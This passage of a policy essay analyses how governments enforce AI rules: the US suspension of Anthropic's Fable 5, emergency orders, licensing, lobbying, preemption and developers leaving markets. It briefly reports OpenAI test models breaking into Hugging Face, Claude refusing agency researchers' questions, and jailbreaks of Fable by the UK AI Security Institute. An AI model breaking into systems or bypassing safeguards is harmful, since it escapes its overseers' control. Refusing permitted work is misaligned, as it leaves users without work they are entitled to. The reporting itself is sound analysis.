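The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, it is unclear why the government had suspended the model. Lutnick wrote only that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He gave no test results and named no standard that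 the model had met.

### A threat that companies believed

The order made later threats believable. At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Braithwaite would predict this response once a regulator has used a severe sanction.

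It was less clear what the companies had learned to fear. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying, "Companies will not screw with the White House." Fear of the White House makes developers obey any request, whether or not it concerns safety. Anthropic's rivals could not have said which rule Anthropic had broken. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set. This is a rough criterion, but developers would need to know how officials measured that level.

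The government could use the sanction partly because Fable was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Even so, some customers claimed to depend on it. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. According to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*, the company argued in its complaint that each day of the suspension disrupted its product and operations. Had the order come a year after launch, many more companies would have been in this position.

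### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic argued that officials had overreacted to a minor flaw. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the response was disproportionate to the findings.

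Officials had some reason to worry about what else people might find. On launch day Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the team extracted harmful answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps. Anthropic replied that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

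If officials could not tell on 12 June whether a universal jailbreak was close, a short halt was a defensible precaution. The scope of the order is harder to defend. Its wording covered foreigners, but it cut off everyone, including Americans who posed no export risk. It also covered Mythos 5, although Anthropic had deliberately given that model fewer safeguards and a jailbreak of Fable revealed nothing new about it.

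A separate concern may explain why the order included Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government had approved the list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms firm when officials asked. If unapproved users were the problem, the government could have frozen the list instead.

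Officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique in Fable by a set date and to send all requests for finding software flaws to Opus 4.8 until then. That would have annoyed programmers, and a clever user might still have disguised a request, but most users would have kept access to the model. In the earlier example of a developer with annualised revenue of $70 billion, an 18-day delay to a new model costs about $170 million, so the choice between a partial block and a full shutdown matters far more than any fine in American law.

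### Whether the process was fair

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, it complained that it had received only verbal evidence. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", so the government never had to justify continuing it.

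Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was legal. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters requiring a licence for particular exports, such as advanced chips for certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the tool familiar but the breadth of its use against Anthropic unprecedented. Fable's users send it questions over the internet and never receive the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as not being an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.

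*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's best argument. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, including some tools for cyber-attacks, so a model's answers might count as controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers to all foreigners, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute.

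Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court settled the matter. The government could therefore still make a threat that had worked once but might not survive a challenge in court. Hawkins's water inspectors were in a similar position.

### An emergency order with a time limit

ARI's proposed emergency order would let officials act as fast as Lutnick did, but it would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to defend it. A statute would name the officials who could issue the order. They could halt training and internal use as well as public release, or recall a model already in use. To uphold the order, a judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

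Under this rule, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court. Officials would have had a weekend to turn Amazon's report into evidence, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of weaker models. The government might have won, because "substantial evidence" is not a demanding standard in American law, but it would have had to identify the harm it feared and explain why the whole model had to go offline. The judge could have held part of the hearing in private to keep the jailbreak secret.

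A halt could outlast the 72-hour limit, because an order stays in force while the court decides. ARI would cap the time the court can take but does not say at how many days. With a 14-day cap, a halt could last 17 days without a judge's approval, one day less than the controls on Fable. Officials could also issue a second order when the first lapsed, unless the statute required new evidence. A cap of a few days would be stricter, but a judge with no technical training might then defer to the government.

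ARI expects officials to rarely need this power, because each developer's safety framework would already state the conditions for stopping. Such conditions would have helped in June. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, but the industry had no agreed way to judge their severity. Afterwards, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. A government could adopt such a scale, but should not leave the scoring to companies whose models would be switched off.

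### Licensing before release

Licensing would require approval in advance. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. After the Fable order, Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government wants to switch models on and off, Congress has to create standards and a defined process. Amodei had called days earlier for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

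The main cost of licensing is that it delays safe models too. The White House had planned a 90-day review window in its voluntary scheme but cut it to 30 days after companies complained that it would slow them down against China, according to the R Street Institute. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait costs a developer about $290 million per model. If instead one release in 20 led to an 18-day emergency halt, the average cost would be less than $9 million per release. On these figures, a licence has to prevent about $280 million more harm per model than an emergency order would to justify the longer wait. It might do so if thieves or attackers could do lasting damage in the first few days after release. A developer could shorten the wait by letting officials test the model while its own staff were still testing it.

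Licences would also give officials power over every developer at every release. An official who wanted a concession on some other matter could delay a licence to get it. A statutory deadline would help if the law treated a missed one as approval, but an overworked agency might then let through models it had not examined.

Revocation, the sanction at the top of the pyramid, would be easier to use if regulators licensed individual models rather than whole companies, because customers could switch to the developer's other models. Revoking the licence of a model that thousands of businesses already depended on would still not be easy. The regulator is in its strongest position before launch, when it can refuse a licence without taking away a service that anyone already uses.

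Requiring a licence only at release may be too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a release licence would not have covered what they did. A regulator that wanted to prevent such incidents would have to license training or internal testing, and decide whether a model was safe to build before anyone could examine it.

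## Enforcing against developers with political influence

A licensing agency keeps its powers only while politicians let it. Scholz's enforcement game assumes that the regulator and the firm have equal power, as Braithwaite pointed out in 1990, and that the firm can only comply or evade. An influential firm can also persuade a legislature to cut the fines without breaking any rule. Braithwaite thought his own theory was even weaker as an account of how regulators behave in practice, because it did not explain how they come to adopt one strategy or another.

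### What influence is worth

Suppose a developer faces a 50 per cent chance of a $600 million fine for something it wants to do. If the legislature cut the maximum fine to $100 million, the expected penalty would fall from $300 million to $50 million, saving the developer $250 million on average. A $10 million lobbying campaign for the cut would therefore pay for itself if it had more than a 4 per cent chance of success. If the original fine were $2.1 billion, the campaign would need only a 1 per cent chance to break even. Severe sanctions thus give firms more reason to lobby against the regulator's powers, an effect that Braithwaite's case for asking for such powers leaves out.

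OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

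Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying in the third quarter, and OpenAI reported $1.53 million. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI's nine-month total of $3.75 million equals about 28 minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year. Meta spent more than that in the third quarter alone, $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

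These figures show how much access the companies buy, but not what they ask officials for. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity evaluations and safety oversight with officials, and POGO notes that some companies favour more regulation.

### Fines, budgets and staff

Legislators in New York and California lowered the maximum fines under their frontier laws before either state had penalised anyone. Colorado went further by replacing its 2024 AI Act, which mainly covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring. xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a new law based on giving notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*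 (2026).

A government can also weaken enforcement by cutting its funding while leaving every sanction in the statute. Ayres and Braithwaite describe how this happened under President Reagan. By 1982, the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 per cent of their 1977 peak. The public reacted badly, and by 1984 enforcement was 30 per cent above that peak. The recovery is encouraging, but a backlash helps only if the harm done in the meantime can be repaired. More recently, the federal government has used funding against state AI regulation. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

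Hiring away officials could be cheaper than lobbying. If developers hired ten of the 40 people who worked on AI safety at the European AI Office, at $1 million a year each, the office would lose a quarter of its specialists for $10 million a year. Officials who hope for such a job might also be lenient with a future employer. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025, later joined Anthropic. Her move shows how small the pool of experts is, though it isn't evidence of leniency, because the institute had no power to punish anyone. A ban on such moves would discourage experts from joining the government, and a paid waiting period of a year would discourage fewer of them.

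Influence can also affect a single case. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the investigation lasted until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. In November 2026, after the story became public, it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

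### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the midterm elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen backed Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Dario Amodei was among the donors to Public First, which wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

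The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the June primary, and other legislators may have taken his defeat as a warning.

The spending also provoked a reaction, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that as of late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future backed 41 winners among 48 candidates, but many of them were in safe seats, so this record is weak evidence of its power. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of California's and Colorado's AI laws, both won seats in Congress. In Florida, Leading the Future spent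 over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Voters' opinions probably mattered more than political spending in 2026. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of respondents said AI would do society more harm than good. Public concern gives a regulator some protection, but that protection depends on AI staying in the news, and companies keep their lobbyists even when AI gets little coverage.

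### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress can override state laws through preemption. Seeking preemption would be a developer's most efficient use of influence, because one federal clause could disable every state's sanctions. Despite several attempts, no federal statute had overridden state AI laws by early December 2026.

| Attempt | Intended effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in a 2025 budget bill | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
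| Executive order, December 2025 | A Justice Department task force sues states over AI laws | No court ruling yet |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Treats state laws that conflict with federal regulation as overridden | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bars states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for AI developers | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

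The FRONTIER Act came from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If New York passed RAISE Act 2.0 during such a period, its requirements for yearly audits and quarterly reports would probably be invalid. Its limit on computing power might survive, because the federal bill does not mention such limits.

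On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. States could then add tougher sanctions to the federal ones. But someone would have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state requires fewer reports than federal law but imposes larger fines.

The best argument for a single national law is that conflicting rules leave firms unsure how to comply. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, gives the example of online safety laws that require firms to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Schruers also worries about the cost to small businesses, but that concern hardly applies to the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶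 operations. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but this figure rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Governors of both parties asked Congress in November to leave states their authority over consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, but their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, so industry influence can still stop Congress from creating a federal ladder of sanctions. The 60-vote requirement also protects state laws from preemption.

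### Whether the theory ignores power

Steve Tombs and David Whyte, British criminologists who study workplace deaths and injuries, see political pressure on regulators as normal. Their *Transcending the Deregulation Debate?* (2013) argues that responsive regulation understates the conflict between business and regulation. Firms pursue profit, safety rules cost money, and how strictly a state enforces them depends largely on the balance of power between business and those it puts at risk. On this view, telling regulators to start with persuasion gives governments that already want less enforcement a respectable way to justify it.

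Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer this criticism. They assume that laws threatening business exist because some group fought for them, and they describe the best policy as the one that responds best to current supporters and opponents. The top sanction in their pyramid is also closing the firm. But this does not explain who would keep the top of the pyramid in place when business wants it gone, and Braithwaite had admitted in 1990 that his theory lacked such an explanation. The criticism is strong on that point, but weaker if it implies that an industry always acts together, since AI money funded both sides of the fight over Bores.

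In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) blames academics and officials, more than the theory's creators, for reducing responsive regulation to the pyramid and neglecting the questions about regulating capitalist economies that were central to the 1992 book. Officials liked the pyramid because it justified their professional autonomy, and scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation when politicians preferred to treat regulation as a technical matter. Legislatures can still adopt the political part of the book, but the laws in California and New York suggest that Mascini has a point, since both include sanctions and neither includes the book's main proposal for controlling influence.

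### Tripartism

That proposal is tripartism, which Ayres and Braithwaite designed to stop an industry from capturing its regulator. It gives a public-interest group three things:

- all the information the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute

Ayres and Braithwaite start from the fact that the repeated meetings that make cooperation possible also make corruption easier. Each side has time to learn whether it can trust the other to keep a dishonest bargain, and an official can collect favours repeatedly. They compare this with police corruption, which is more common in squads that deal with illegal gambling than in those that deal with burglars. Frontier AI has very few firms, and a standing team of examiners like the one ARI proposes would meet them often.

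The usual remedies for regulatory capture are to rotate inspectors and limit their discretion. Both also damage cooperation, because a new official does not know the firm and an official with limited discretion can't reward it for a better solution. Tripartism leaves the relationship in place and adds a public interest group to observe it. A developer that has won over the regulator must then also win over the group, which can sue the developer itself or publicly criticize officials who let a breach pass. If the regulator and the group each wrongly excuse one breach in five, independently of each other, one in 25 escapes both. The share would be higher if the developer had won them over together.

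The group could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups, and rivals within each group, to see the same information and compete for the seat, rather than appointing another guardian to watch the group and then another to watch that one. They also thought some capture is good for the public. A well-informed group could see, for example, that the regulator in Scholz's pollution case made a good bargain by not insisting on the scrubber.

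Ayres and Braithwaite would let the state or a council of groups choose which group represents the public in negotiations. They refuse to define the public interest in advance, so a union could fill the role, or even a trade association of the firm's customers. In AI, developers' money could compromise the choice. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. If that nonprofit sat in on negotiations with OpenAI, a competitor would be funding the public's representative. A sensible minimum would be to ban the group from taking money from any regulated developer.

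**Could the group cause deadlock?** Ayres and Braithwaite prefer a single group to several, partly to avoid delay, and they limit the simplest version of their proposal to enforcing existing rules. The group has a seat but no veto, so the regulator can settle without its agreement. The group could still sue afterwards, which would make developers less willing to settle.

A group that sues whenever it disagrees with the regulator could become a shadow regulator. It could punish a developer that has just admitted a violation and agreed to fix it, leaving the developer with Scholz's sucker's payoff, punishment in return for cooperation. Under the US Clean Water Act, citizens who want to sue a polluter must usually give 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the case in court. An AI law could set similar limits, and could also block private suits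 while a developer is keeping to a published undertaking.

Secrecy is the hardest problem for AI. Ayres and Braithwaite would give the group and all its members the regulator's information, but an AI regulator's files may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards. Legislators could restrict those files to a few vetted representatives, but rivals would then find it harder to tell when those representatives had become too lenient. The restriction should therefore cover only technical details that could help an attacker, and leave correspondence and settlement terms open.

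No major AI law grants all three rights. The EU comes closest on the right to sue, because approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider, and an independent scientific panel can alert the office to serious risks. None of these groups has a right to sit in on the office's negotiations. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents and lets employees sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking its frontier AI law. New York also leaves penalties to its attorney general.

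### Punishing a developer's politics

A government can also sanction a developer that displeases it. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic had insisted on contract terms limiting how the government could use its models and had spoken publicly about its concerns. The designation let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products, a much wider penalty than cancelling a contract.

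Anthropic challenged the two orders in different courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Permanent ban on the measures | Order stands, by two votes to one |

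Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that California judge Rita Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, she left the Pentagon free to drop Anthropic's Claude models and choose another supplier, but not to tell military contractors to stop unrelated business with the company.

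The appeals court gave more weight to the department's fear that a model might refuse to work during an operation and cause deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence, which included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A military buyer has good reason to want a tool without such limits. The department could have dealt with much of that risk by choosing another supplier for its own systems, as Judge Lin allowed, but the appeals court accepted that no milder measure would be enough.

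Anthropic lost business under the two orders because of limits it had placed on its own product, not because it had broken a safety rule. Developers that place similar limits now have to consider the same risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do.

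Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw that officials with wide discretion might victimise the innocent. They wanted firms to be able to appeal to independent courts, and they wanted legislatures to limit both the size of sanctions and the offences that could trigger them. Anthropic was able to challenge its designation in court, although Judge Lin's final ruling came 177 days after the designation. The limit on offences failed because the appeals court interpreted the law so broadly that almost any supplier that restricts how the government uses its product could count as a risk.

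In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

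Congress could settle the matter faster by limiting the power to suppliers that act with hostile intent, as the dissenting judge read the statute. It could also make prior notice a condition of any order. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the department skipped procedures that the statute required it to follow before acting, and the court excused this as harmless error.

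## Enforcing against developers that can move elsewhere

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and did not relocate. A developer that dislikes its treatment could also leave, and a government that fears losing one may soften its rules before any developer has moved. How much the threat matters depends on what the developer would move.

### What a developer can move

A company can change its legal seat, relocate its staff, train its models in another country, or stop offering a product somewhere. Each move has different drawbacks for the company and lets it avoid a different regulator.

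| What moves | What it costs the developer | Power it escapes | Power that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Lawyers, perhaps tax, and any official who must consent | Company law, and regulators whose authority depends on the firm's address | Rules on products, wherever it sells |
| Staff | Researchers who would sooner join a rival than emigrate | Local protection for whistleblowers, and inspectors who can call at the office | Rules on products, wherever it sells |
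| Training computers | New buildings and power supplies, or rent and some delay | Limits on training inside the territory | Export controls on chips, and rules on the finished model |
| Product launches | The profit from customers there | Rules on products sold there | The governments of the places where it trains and works |

The first three moves weaken power based on location, which a government has because the company, its people or its machines are inside its borders. Only giving up a launch weakens power based on access to customers. Moving an office therefore doesn't escape both, though companies often talk as if it would. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Scott Wiener, who introduced California's SB 1047, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it had its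 headquarters.

A regulator that controls access to customers can also influence what developers do abroad. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it trained the model before selling it in Europe, even if the training took place entirely in Texas. But this power does not extend to models kept for internal use. Only the government of the place where the company and its computers are located can regulate those, and for most of the leading developers that is the United States.

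### When leaving is cheaper than paying

Suppose a developer has revenue of $70 billion a year and keeps 40 per cent of each sale after the cost of serving the customer. A regulator threatens it with a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $2.1 billion. The developer could refuse to pay and leave the market. Leaving would cost it $5.6 billion a year if that market supplies 20 per cent of its sales, but $0.28 billion a year if it supplies 1 per cent.

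A fine is paid once, but lost profit recurs every year. The last column of the table therefore adds up the future losses using Scholz's discount factor (w) of 0.8 for an ordinary company, which makes a permanent loss worth five times the yearly amount.

| Market's share of sales | Profit lost in one year | Profit lost for good, at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| 7.5% | $2.1 billion | $10.5 billion |
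| 1.5% | $0.42 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 1% | $0.28 billion | $1.4 billion |

A developer that looks only a year ahead would leave any market worth less than 7.5 per cent of its sales to avoid this fine. One that expects to be in business for a long time would leave only markets worth less than 1.5 per cent. These thresholds are the same for developers of any size, because the fine and the lost profit both grow in proportion to revenue.

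A large market such as the EU can therefore threaten a percentage of worldwide turnover and expect the company to stay. If a country with 1 per cent of the developer's sales copied the European formula, the developer could avoid the fine by leaving. A fine of 3 per cent of local sales wouldn't help much either, since it comes to $21 million. The largest fine the country can enforce in practice is the value of its market to the developer, which here is between $0.28 billion and $1.4 billion. In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, a fine had to reach $580 million to deter. A small country could impose that on a patient developer, but not on one focused on this year's race.

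The example omits several factors that make leaving more costly than the table shows. A market worth 1 per cent today may be worth 5 per cent in three years, and rivals will take the customers the developer abandons. Other governments may copy the rule, so the developer would lose the market without escaping the rule. Multinational customers may not want a supplier that is missing from one of their countries. Other omitted factors make leaving more attractive. The developer may face heavy compliance costs as well as the fine, and it can leave temporarily. It would still owe the fine for what it did before it left, but the country would need assets it could seize, since American courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties.

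When Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, the company complained that this was far more than it had earned in Italy at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026). A firm that compared only those two figures would have left, but OpenAI stayed and sued, presumably because Italy was a growing market and part of a much larger one.

### Threats to leave

Sam Altman told reporters in London in May 2023 that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, then a draft, but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. *Time* reported the following month that OpenAI had also been lobbying privately to soften the draft. By 2025 OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice. Europe was probably too valuable to abandon even in 2023, so Altman's first remark makes most sense as part of the lobbying.

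In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if officials blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having any plan to leave. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had a role in the restructuring because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the law protects charitable assets. If OpenAI had tried to leave, Bonta would have scrutinized any transfer of those assets, and the company would have had to relocate researchers who mostly lived around San Francisco. In October Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring, and listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the concessions he had won. The possibility of a move therefore affected the negotiation, though outsiders can't tell how much.

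Companies more often carry out smaller threats, such as delaying a product. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information, and launched it a month later with extra privacy controls. Meta paused its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 and released it the following March with fewer features. In both cases a regulator got changes, or at least caution, without imposing a penalty.

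*DMA e Apple* (Palmieri, 2026) reports that Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU in June 2026. *Siri AI in ritardo in Europa* (Galluccio, 2026) adds that Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, while Brussels called the delay the company's own choice. Withholding one product is a more believable threat than leaving because the company can keep selling its others, as Apple did with its phones. If the product would have added 5 per cent to the profit from a market worth 20 per cent of sales, withholding it costs the developer in the example $280 million a year, the same as quitting a market worth 1 per cent of sales. Meanwhile, customers who can't get the product complain to their own government.

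When a company says the law prevents it from launching, officials cannot easily tell whether the obstacle is real or a bargaining move. They can ask which duty the company cannot meet and what change would let it launch, and a company with a real obstacle should be able to answer.

### Two blocks in Italy

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has used its power over access against two AI developers, with opposite results. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI shut the service off in Italy. On 11 April the authority set conditions for the company's return, including better information for users and an advertising campaign about how ChatGPT uses data. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian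 Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) reports that the block had ended by 28 April, 29 days after it began.

The hard sanction, clear conditions for lifting it and quick return of the service seem to fit what the designers of enforcement pyramids hoped for. However, the Garante later found that OpenAI had never run the campaign properly. By letting the service return, the authority had given up its best means of enforcing the remaining conditions.

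On 30 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, on the same day that it received the company's reply to its questions. Garante Privacy (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" because DeepSeek had declared that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, the website still worked and Italians were using it, which was enough to bring it under European law. The Garante's annual report for 2025, summarised in La Tecnica della Scuola's *Dal deepfake ai dati degli studenti*, describes a final ban on the Chinese companies behind a well-known AI service, evidently DeepSeek, and the removal of its app from Italian stores.

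OpenAI had more to lose from a block in Italy than DeepSeek did, because it was selling subscriptions and hoped to sell many more across Europe. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, and the company publishes its models for anyone to download, so an Italian business could keep using them through another host. Such a company loses very little when a regulator blocks its chatbot.

DeepSeek did, however, cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which also handles consumer protection and was investigating it for failing to warn users that its answers could be false. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the authority closed the case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments, including warnings in Italian below the box where users type. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms of use, and the commitments have no end date,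 according to Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek e allucinazioni*. Eleven months earlier, it had denied that it operated in the country. A warning banner costs little and the alternative was a possible fine, whereas obeying the Garante could have meant changing how it collected and stored data. DeepSeek seems to have decided case by case whether an Italian regulator was worth answering, and it agreed to the competition authority's more modest request.

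### How an Irish office undid the Italian fine

The Garante continued investigating OpenAI after ChatGPT returned. It fined the company €15 million in a decision adopted on 2 November 2024 and announced in December. It charged OpenAI with failing to report the March 2023 leak, training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, telling users too little, not checking their ages, and not carrying out the advertising campaign. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision without considering any of these charges.

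The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, should have handed its case against OpenAI to Ireland in February 2024. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no office in Europe, so each country's data protection authority could act against it. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the leak, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's European establishment. Under EU data protection law, a company with such an establishment answers mainly to that country's authority, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. The court relied on a European Data Protection Board opinion that a pending case moves with the company until an authority has taken a final decision.

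The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that ended before the Irish recognition, and had sent Ireland only its papers on the continuing ones. The court replied that a regulator would then have to judge the substance of a breach to find out whether it had jurisdiction. The other European authorities with open cases against OpenAI had passed them to Ireland.

The court did not find that OpenAI had opened the office to escape the Garante, and a company planning to sell across Europe needs one anyway. But the ruling shows other developers that opening an office can help them avoid a national regulator. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the choice of country "a strategic lever for risk management". The Garante can still act against companies that have no office in the Union. In July 2026 it fined the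 American company Character Technologies €158,000, partly for being late to name a representative in the Union, as firms with no establishment there must do (Radiocor's *AI*).

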